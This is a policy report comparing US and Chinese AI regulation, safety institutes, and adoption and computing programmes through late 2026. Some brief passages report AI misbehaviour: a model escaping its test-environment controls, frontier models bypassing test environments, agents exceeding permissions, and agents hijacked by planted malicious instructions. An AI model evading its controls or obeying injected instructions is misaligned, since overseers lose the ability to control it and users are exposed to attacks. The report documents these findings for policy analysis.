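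The CAC is in charge of a planned mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is leading the drafting with an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) reports that the standard will turn broad safety limits into requirements that laboratories can test, and provide a legal basis for supervision and market access. The standard is meant to address agents that exceed their permissions, misuse tools or depart from the user's intention. But it covers only products and services for the public, so an agent that a developer uses solely for its own research would apparently fall outside it.

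In April 2026, five departments issued binding rules on human-like AI services, which imitate human personality and conversation, often as companions. The rules took effect on 15 July. Xinhua reports that they require security assessments and algorithm filings, and propose a "sandbox" where companies can test services under supervision.

The December 2025 draft proposed protections for vulnerable customers: a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human takeover when a user spoke of suicide, and a guardian's consent before minors used emotional companions. These would apply to a simple companion app as well as to one built on a frontier model. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba were to disable human-like custom agents as the rules approached, so the rules had begun to change products before they took effect.

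### The AI law

The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023 and again in 2024. The 2025 plan dropped the draft and mentioned only legislative work to promote AI's healthy development. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. That is a weaker commitment than the 2023 plan, when the State Council expected to submit a draft to the legislature.

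The State Council did not publicly explain the change. Departmental rules are easier to revise than a statute, which is useful when the technology changes every few months, but their legal basis is narrower. The Interim Measures rest on laws about cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress, which support content and privacy duties better than they would support something like a licence for training a very large model.

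### What is known of enforcement

Most enforcement happens before launch, when officials can hold up a filing until the company changes its model, so there is little public evidence of it. The visible cases mostly involve products that officials considered harmful or companies that skipped the procedures. In Chongqing, for instance, a local CAC office ordered a small company to stop offering ChatGPT through its website, which it had done without a security assessment.

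The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. In June 2025 it reported that the first phase of one against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps and agents, and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. Its targets included unfiled services, video face-swapping tools, badly managed training data and missing labels. These totals show that the CAC acts on its rules, but they combine minor and serious violations and don't measure what share of violators it catches.

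None of this shows how China would treat a developer whose model evaded its controls. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called in September 2026 for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems. Her warning suggests that regulators take the problem seriously, but developers cannot infer from it what penalty they would face.

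### Has China loosened or tightened?

The answer depends partly on the starting point. China clearly loosened between the April 2023 draft and the July text, but the draft was never in force. Compared with the rules that took effect that August, the record differs by subject:

| Subject | August 2023 | Late 2026 | Change in binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Political limits, assessment before public release, basic labelling | The same limits, numerical tests, detailed labelling, higher fines | Tighter |
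| Consumer protection | Privacy, complaints, measures against overuse by minors | Additional rules for human-like services | Tighter |
| Frontier safety | No specific duties in the Interim Measures | Three frameworks, an agent policy, a mandatory standard in preparation | Little so far |

The government's priorities are the strongest evidence that China has loosened its approach to AI regulation. It dropped its draft AI law from the legislative plan, exempted research from the Interim Measures and pushed companies to adopt AI. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China gave development opportunities more weight than risks in both rhetoric and practice. Published tests may also have made compliance easier for developers, since a company can prepare more readily for a known pass mark than for an official's unstated preferences.

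China has favoured growth while also adding duties for AI companies. A company releasing a companion chatbot in late 2026 must comply with more rules than it would have in August 2023, and it risks a larger fine. The evidence for tightening is good on content and consumer protection, where the new duties bind companies.

Chinese officials' concern about frontier safety has grown much faster than developers' legal obligations. The mandatory agent standard could narrow that gap if its final text includes tests for agents that act outside their instructions. Even then, the standard would apply only once a company offered an agent to the public, and the Interim Measures would still not cover the training and internal use of the most capable models before release.

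## What do the two governments' AI safety bodies do?

The CAC can delay a chatbot's release, but its tests mostly concern what the chatbot says. In both countries, other organisations study whether a model could help someone attack a network or make a weapon, but none of them can stop a release.

### From AISI to CAISI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST in November 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and did not require the companies to delay or change a model because of what the testers found. The institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested models from both companies. The US institute's other work that year, according to NIST, included draft guidance for developers and an international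 network of similar institutes.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But AISI had issued only voluntary guidance, so it had no power to limit innovators. Carvao (2025) found the statement somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick also promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards.

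The task list in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* shows more precisely what changed:

- Dropped: safety as the stated purpose. The word appears only in the institute's old name. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples, so loss of control is not among the named priorities.
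- Kept: the place inside NIST, voluntary agreements with developers, tests for national security risks, guidelines, and coordination with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.
- Added: comparing American models with those of adversaries, tracking the adoption of foreign AI, looking for backdoors and foreign influence, opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and securing American dominance of international standards.

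Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). This description fits the testing, which the AI Action Plan endorsed a month later, but he leaves out the additions to the mission, most of which concern America's position against other countries.

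CAISI also took on work that helps the government adopt AI. In March 2026 it agreed to develop evaluation methods for USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out generative AI (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*).

### How CAISI measures Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models, which covered three from DeepSeek. It found them weaker than the leading American models and much easier to hijack. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted in the material the agents were working with.

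Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, both Chinese models solved 40% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. In mathematics, Kimi slightly outscored GPT-5 on one of two tests. CAISI also measured how often the models' answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English.

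The most cited result came in May 2026, when CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The evaluation used nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

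CAISI combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each model is treated as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of many models on many tasks to get one ability score per model. It gave the five fields equal weight and put the scores on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each plus or minus 28 points. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

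The lag in months comes from asking when American models had reached V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were only about two months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
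| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Translating software between languages (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek's report did not include the first three benchmarks, where V4 Pro did worst. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on competition mathematics, but all three models score so highly that the test can hardly separate them. The eight-month figure therefore depends mostly on the harder tasks, and a different mix would give a different lag. The figure also measures time rather than ability, so if American models improve faster, a constant lag of eight months means a growing gap in what the models can do.

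In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, performed as well as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. These results suggest a smaller lag than V4 Pro's, though the two Chinese models come from different developers and were tested on slightly different benchmarks.

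The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

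Later that month CAISI and its British counterpart tested the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model scored 32% on an exploit-building benchmark, against 24% for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed. It did not run code of its own choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. This test was narrower than the one of V4 Pro, and the overall estimate of K3's cyber ability came from the exploit-building benchmark alone.

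### Safety tests or a scoreboard?

Critics have objected that CAISI's reports on Chinese models mix safety testing with economic competition. CAISI's mandate encourages this mixing by listing vulnerabilities alongside "the state of international AI competition." The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, includes Z.ai's revenue and stock market value, which have no bearing on whether the model is safe. CAISI's test of political bias checks only for the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so it could not detect a model that repeated another government's.

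Some of CAISI's supporters value the reports for the same reason. In a June 2026 letter, the office of Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praises CAISI for publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

The objection does not invalidate the measurements. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. It also published findings that favour the Chinese companies, including that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more. The bigger problem is that all the evaluations described here since the change of name concern Chinese models, and CAISI has published nothing as detailed about the American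 models it tests before release. Readers can therefore learn much more from the US government about the weaknesses of GLM-5.2 than about those of GPT-5.5.

### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI has better access to unreleased models than its size would suggest. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would hide. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

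CAISI's political position is much weaker. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The Commerce Department also deleted a section about the May agreements from its website without explanation.

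Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The ban was apparently incomplete, since the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. Both models are Chinese, so the ban may exempt foreign models, but the administration has not explained its policy. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

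By then it also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its website, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the June 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The centre receives $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer puts the centre's total budget for 2026 at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. A bill before the House in mid-2026 would have raised the centre's funding to $20 million and written its tasks into law, making it harder for a president to abolish or redirect the centre.

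More money alone would not give CAISI influence. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. CAISI seems to have tested the blocked model days before it went offline, and officials briefed Fall on its abilities, but the test results apparently had little effect on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to Trump had more influence. The government can therefore restrain an American developer, but it does not leave that decision to the people who understand the model best.

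### China's network

China has no single office like CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 around the time of the Paris AI summit, is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

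CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. It has no known budget comparable to CAISI's. Its members do most of the technical work under their own names, which gives it access to many more researchers than a small secretariat could employ but makes it difficult to say which of their findings have official backing.

The Shanghai laboratory has done the work closest to CAISI's tests for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety. The framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk:

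- Below the yellow line (the green zone), a developer can release the model and keep monitoring it.
- Between the lines (the yellow zone), it should strengthen safeguards and restrict how people can use the model.
- Above the red line (the red zone), it should suspend development or release.

This is more specific than TC260's first official framework. The laboratory also tried the method on Chinese and American models and placed none of them in the red zone. Most fell in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the testers could not rule out yellow for most models on biological and chemical risks. But the laboratory also develops its own family of language models, and it has no power to make other companies follow the framework.

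CAICT works more closely with industry. Since 2024 it has run a safety benchmark that at first emphasized content, data protection and ethics. In December 2024, an industry alliance that it helps lead persuaded 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to sign voluntary safety commitments. These resemble the promises that American developers made to Biden.

In July 2026, a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build another benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark is meant to measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Its methods include fuzzing (feeding a system large numbers of unexpected inputs to make it fail) and prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

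The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, as does TC260's 2024 document on testing chatbots, so the ministry's centre has probably adopted the same list. If so, the new benchmark would make existing content tests more standardised and harder to pass by luck, but would add little on weapons or loss of control. Its stated purpose is to help industry comply.

### Have the bodies become more alike?

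| | CAISI | CnAISDA and its members |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One office inside NIST | Universities, laboratories and state institutes |
| Mandate | Test for security risks, compare rivals' models, develop voluntary standards | Represent China abroad; members test models and write frameworks |
| Power over developers | None | None |
| Resources | $10 million a year plus a loan; less than a third of UK AISI's staff | No known joint budget; members use their own staff |
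| Access to models | Before release, by voluntary agreement | Published tests mostly on models already available |
| Publications | Detailed reports on Chinese models; none by November 2026 | A risk framework and tests of Chinese and American models |

In 2023 the United States had a safety institute and China had no counterpart. Both countries now have a body that meets foreign institutes and depends on developers' goodwill. Each body is also supposed to serve national development as well as safety. CnAISDA's name includes both goals, and Lutnick wrote both into CAISI's tasks. The two bodies also test for some of the same risks, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons.

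The two governments' bodies differ most in their access to models before release. CAISI can examine an unreleased American model with its safeguards removed, and no Chinese institute is known to have a comparable arrangement with several leading developers. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, according to The Straits Times, but developers can choose not to. UK AISI ran the August 2026 test in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the controls of its test environment.

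In 2025 Just Security considered American safety work much more mature than China's and the two countries still far apart in absolute terms. CAISI has since lost its directors and its publications, which has narrowed the gap in what outsiders can learn from the two sides. China has not built anything equivalent to CAISI's pre-release testing.

The CAC's checks before release are compulsory, which gives Chinese testers a possible route to influence that CAISI lacks. If the CAC added the new benchmark or the Shanghai laboratory's tests for dangerous abilities to its filing procedure, a bad result could keep a model off the market. The CAC has not announced either step.

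## What are AI Plus and the AI part of the 15th Five-Year Plan?

Premier Li Qiang introduced the AI Plus initiative in March 2024, in his annual work report to the National People's Congress. The name echoes Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to bring Chinese industries online. Li set no targets for AI Plus in that report. A year later he was more specific, promising support for the wide use of large models and for products such as AI phones, connected cars and robots.

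The State Council turned the slogan into a programme with its AI Plus opinions, which it approved on 31 July 2025, according to SESEC, and published on 26 August.

### Six fields and two percentages

The opinions cover six fields. The examples below come from the translation by CSET:

| Field | What the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for research, shared scientific datasets, faster product development |
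| Industry | AI in design, production and supply chains; farm drones and robots; more automated services |
| Consumption | AI phones, cars, wearable devices and household robots |
| Public welfare | Virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, care for elderly people, AI skills training |
| Governance | AI in city management, government services, policing and control of online content |
| International cooperation | Open-source models, help for developing countries, a leading role for the United Nations |

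Some of these aims are in some tension with China's rules for AI services. The State Council encouraged AI products that offer companionship and emotional comfort, but the binding April 2026 rules on human-like services now regulate this kind of product.

The two main numerical targets are for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A smart terminal is a device with AI built in, such as a phone, a car or a robot. The only aim for 2035 is a general one, that China will have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

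### What would 70% penetration mean?

English versions of the target differ. CSET's translation uses "penetration" for 2027 and "adoption" for 2030, but the Chinese text uses the same word, *pujilü*, both times. The Chinese text also refers to "applications such as" terminals and agents, so the list is open-ended. The state broadcaster CGTN reported a target for smart terminals alone in *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025).

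The opinions also don't define what the 70% is a share of. If a country has 100 companies of equal size, 70 of them might buy an AI agent that one in ten of their employees uses. Penetration would then be 70% when measured by companies but 7% when measured by workers.

Devices raise a similar problem. If AI phones make up 70% of sales and people replace a quarter of all phones each year, only 17.5% of the phones in use after one year are AI phones (0.70 × 0.25), assuming there were none before. A manufacturer could also turn millions of old phones into AI phones at once with a software update.

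Agents are even harder to count, because one employee may run twenty while a bank may serve a million customers with one. Researchers could survey people or companies about whether they use agents, but the result would depend heavily on whether "use" means once a month or all day.

The State Council gave no baseline either, so nobody outside government can tell how far the country was from its targets in August 2025. Local officials can therefore choose a flattering measure. Chongqing's AI Plus plan, for example, promises more than 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national target. Officials can learn from the percentages what their superiors want, but the figures would be poor evidence of how much AI the Chinese economy uses.

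### What the Five-Year Plan adds

The Party leadership set the direction of the 15th Five-Year Plan before the legislature voted on it. The Central Committee adopted its *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) on 23 October 2025 and published them five days later. In them, it called for full implementation of AI Plus, for China to take the lead in industrial uses of AI, and for better AI laws, policies and ethical guidelines.

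The National People's Congress passed the Plan on 12 March 2026, and the government published it the next day, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in the Plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. His count appears in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert comments from Stanford. Part of the increase is because officials wrote the earlier plan before ChatGPT existed.

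#### Adoption

The Plan repeats the six fields of AI Plus but leaves out the 70% and 90% targets. The translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* lists 20 main indicators for the whole economy. None of them measures AI, so an official could fail on AI adoption without missing any of them. The closest indicator is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which is to rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. The government classes this figure as "anticipatory", meaning that it expects the result, while its targets for forest cover and grain production are "binding".

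#### Chips and self-reliance

The Plan's strongest language is about supply. It promises "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models are not on that list but appear in the next section, among the frontier technologies that the state will support. MIT FutureTech, though, translates the phrase as "extraordinary measures" and connects it with China's bid to lead in AI and quantum technology.

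This order makes sense if Chinese leaders see chips as the main obstacle. The Plan calls for high-performance AI chips, better advanced manufacturing processes and an "independent, controllable" combination of hardware and software. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, also writing in DigiChina, sees the Plan as an attempt to strengthen every layer of the technology at once, whereas earlier policy concentrated on catching up in chip manufacturing. He considers it more security-driven than the previous plan, which predates the main American chip controls.

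#### Basic research

The Plan sets a target for total spending on research and development to grow by more than 7% a year, which would make it at least 40% higher after five years, adjusted for inflation. The target covers all fields, and the Plan sets no amount for AI. It also promises a "marked increase" in the share of spending that goes to basic research, but gives no figure.

The AI research priorities include new model architectures, more efficient training and interpretability. The US AI Action Plan also includes interpretability, but the Chinese text lists it briefly among key algorithms and does not present it as a way to keep advanced models under control.

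#### Employment

The State Council told officials in 2025 to steer innovation toward areas that create many jobs, and to use AI agents where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. The Plan adds a survey of AI's effects on employment, retraining for people who must change jobs, and help for companies in keeping their staff. It also aims to keep urban unemployment below 5.5%.

None of these measures requires a company to wait before replacing workers with AI. If the adoption and employment targets conflicted, officials would have to decide which mattered more, and the Plan has no rule for this.

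#### Safety and governance

The last of the 14 numbered items in the AI Plus opinions covers safety. It tells officials to guard against risks from opaque models, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and algorithmic bias. It calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, under an "inclusive and prudent approach with categorized and graded management". In Chinese policy, "inclusive and prudent" usually means giving a new industry room to grow before regulating it heavily.

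The Five-Year Plan's main passage on AI safety is in the last of three chapters on digital development, after those on computing and adoption. In it, the government promises a "full-lifecycle AI risk management system" and a framework for "security monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". It also plans to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessment, which the CAC already runs.

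Chinese plans often put safeguards near the end, so a safeguard's position is weak evidence of its priority. The wording is more informative. Neither passage mentions loss of control, although TC260 had made preventing it a governing principle in September 2025. The Party's Recommendations listed AI among the new fields in which China should build up its national security capacity, but the matching passage of the Plan refers only to "emerging fields".

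The Plan also endorses "trigger-based regulation" for new industries. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in DigiChina that under this approach regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. She thinks China has treated generative AI in a similarly permissive way. The approach can work well for fraud or misleading advertising, where officials can correct the harm after the first cases, but it is poorly suited to irreversible accidents.

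### From the State Council to the factory

The opinions put the NDRC in charge of coordination, and ministries responded with plans for their own sectors. The NDRC and the energy regulator published a plan for the power and fuel industries (NDRC's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025)), and CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* covers schools.

Manufacturing shows the process in most detail. In the State Council's opinions, industry gets a few paragraphs about using AI in design, testing, production and operations. Eight government bodies then turned these into a programme, which they completed in December 2025 and published on 7 January 2026. They included the industry ministry, the CAC, and the commission that supervises the largest state-owned companies. In the translation by CSET, the programme has these targets for 2027:

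- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical uses of AI for other companies to copy
- 1,000 benchmark companies
- two or three companies with global influence over the products and suppliers around them.

These are easier to check than a 70% penetration rate, because a ministry can publish a list of 1,000 benchmark companies for outsiders to read. But the ministry decides what counts as a benchmark company, and the list would not show whether AI had made any of them more productive.

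Suppose a medium-sized factory wants software that predicts when its machines will fail. Under the programme, a team of visiting experts could advise the factory, and a government guideline would set out the steps for introducing AI. The local government could give it a "compute voucher" or a "model voucher" to reduce the cost. A specialist supplier would adapt an existing model to the factory's machines. If the project succeeded, officials could publicise it as an example for similar companies.

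The programme gives state-owned companies a different role. It encourages those under central control to adopt AI first, try out agents and open their operations to AI suppliers. This gives young AI companies large customers with real production data, which a subsidy can't provide. The government appoints the heads of these state-owned companies, so encouragement from their supervising commission carries more weight than it would with a private manufacturer. The State Council also wants better rules for judging state investments in AI and more tolerance of failed trials, presumably because managers who fear blame for losses will avoid experiments.

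To help spread successful AI applications, national pilot bases are to develop and test ones that other companies can reuse, while high-tech zones bring suppliers and customers together. The opinions mention government procurement as another source of demand, and the Five-Year Plan encourages agencies to buy computing services and more Chinese-developed products.

Much of the money comes from banks. According to Triolo, some large Chinese banks were aiming in March 2026 to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30%. Loans to small and medium-sized technology companies stood at 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025. The central bank supports this lending by supplying banks with cheap funds, and in May 2025 it expanded its programme for innovation and equipment upgrades from 500 billion to 800 billion yuan. These sums cover technology in general, so they don't measure how much lending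 AI Plus has produced. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* notes that the State Council also wants private investors to provide long-term capital.

Some results were visible in 2026. The manufacturing programme called for common protocols that let agents work together and for ways to verify an agent's identity. The national standard of June 2026 on connecting agents addressed both. The programme also promised production lines for humanoid robots. According to Brookings, companies such as Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot were competing to build thousands of these robots. But they had started before the programme, so it was only partly responsible.

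Both results concern the supply of AI. A standard makes agents easier to connect and a production line makes robots cheaper, but neither is evidence of how many factories use agents or robots, or what the factories gain. In DigiChina, Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, similarly criticizes the whole Five-Year Plan for listing many aspirations but leaving practical questions open, such as which companies will get access to state research data.

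### Is this a frontier policy?

AI Plus aims mainly to accelerate the adoption of AI. The opinions place their sections on better models and computing under the heading of "basic support capabilities" for the initiative. The first calls for basic research, new architectures and more efficient training, and the second supports very large computing clusters. The opinions never mention artificial general intelligence.

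This fits the contrast Kyle Chan draws in a Brookings article between the American pursuit of AGI and China's races for efficiency, adoption and physical products. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope of reaching AGI, while Chinese developers, he writes, talk less about AGI as a turning point in history.

The efficiency race is partly about doing more with fewer chips. One method is quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 terabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, but 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits. According to Chan, Alibaba has used quantisation to halve its models' memory needs without losing performance, and Moonshot has built it into training. Chan also acknowledges that some Chinese developers may have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, which would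 make them look more efficient than they are. He considers this only part of the explanation, because Chinese laboratories have published real technical advances.

As evidence of adoption, Chan cites Chinese open-weight models, which have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. He also cites physical products, including delivery drones, robotaxis and phones whose assistants operate other apps. Zhang reports that robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities by March 2026, while companies could operate them commercially in six American cities.

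Chan's description of what Chinese companies are doing is convincing, but it is weaker evidence of what they ultimately want. He attributes their approach partly to American export controls and smaller budgets, which limit how much computing power they can buy. A laboratory that wanted to build AGI with too few chips would also work hard on efficiency, and it might release its models openly to attract users and developers it could not reach through American cloud companies.

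Some Chinese companies state the goal openly. Chan names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to his argument. In September 2025 Wu described AGI as a step toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. These are major exceptions because DeepSeek is China's best-known AI laboratory, and Alibaba develops the Qwen models and runs one of the country's largest cloud businesses.

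There is less evidence about officials. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI of the kind that already exists. The Five-Year Plan is similarly ambiguous. EUCLERA renders the passage as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", while Triolo reads it as a reference to AGI. A separate item on brain science more clearly calls for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". The manufacturing programme also supports laboratories that study brain-inspired AI and world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change).

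Johanna Costigan, one of the editors of the DigiChina forum, calls official signals on AGI sparse but finds it significant that they exist at all. That seems the best reading. Chinese leaders support general AI as a research goal and have approved chips and computing clusters that would help achieve it. But they have published no deadline, budget or measure of progress for AGI, although they have set various numerical targets for AI adoption.

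China's policy on foreign chips is also evidence against an all-out race. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, China restricted imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Chan. If the government expected AGI within a year or two, it would probably have bought as many of the chips as it could. Restricting them might make sense if it expected a longer contest and accepted slower progress now in return for secure supplies later. Public documents cannot rule out a secret AGI programme, but it would still need chips.

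The US AI Action Plan also promotes adoption. It proposes regulatory sandboxes and access to language models for federal employees whose work could benefit. China's Five-Year Plan also supports sandboxes for new industries. But the American plan sets no target for the national adoption rate, and the US government has no equivalent of China's central state-owned companies that it could tell to adopt AI first.

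Chorzempa finds the two plans strikingly similar in outlook. Both treat AI as crucial to competition between the countries, support open models despite their risks and promise to speed up both development and use. He sees the role of the state as the main difference. Washington concentrates on removing obstacles, while Beijing organises supply and demand. The comparison is more informative about stated aims than about results, since a Chinese factory that buys an agent with a voucher and an American one that buys it to cut costs may end up using the same software.

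## What are the two states building in computing and AI for science?

Both governments want more data centres, which laboratories need to train AI and factories need to adopt it. Both also have programmes to apply AI to scientific research. The American programme that most resembles a state project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered on 24 November 2025.

### The Genesis Mission

The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) puts the Department of Energy in charge of an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform is to combine supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, AI agents and robotic laboratories. If a chemist wanted a better battery material, for example, an agent would propose candidates, a supercomputer would simulate them, and a robotic laboratory would make and test the best ones. The results would go back to the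 model, which would propose the next batch, in what the White House calls a closed loop.

Much of the equipment and expertise is in the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. According to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026), the Oak Ridge laboratory is contributing two new computing systems, Discovery and Lux, and the department's partners include Anthropic, Oracle and Nvidia.

The order has a tight schedule, counted from the day Trump signed it:

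| Deadline | Task for the energy secretary |
|---|---|
| 60 days (January 2026) | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
| 90 days (February) | Identify available federal and industry computing |
| 120 days (March) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely |
| 240 days (July) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 days (August) | "Seek to demonstrate" a first working version on at least one challenge |
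| One year (November) | Report to the president, then every year |

The department showed the platform on 22 July 2026, about a month before the 270-day deadline. The demonstration followed several delays and was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience (FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*). The video showed a single login for laboratories, universities and companies, and a "Model Access Gateway" that lets researchers choose a frontier model and start using it without a procurement process. These features would save scientists time, but a video is weak evidence of how well the whole loop works.

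At the same event the department announced 278 awards to research teams from 342 institutions. It had allocated $250 million, an average of about $900,000 per team, although the largest project, on nuclear energy, is to receive $60 million over three years. In October it added 18 awards and put the first year's total at 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) puts the new awards for larger teams at $159 million.

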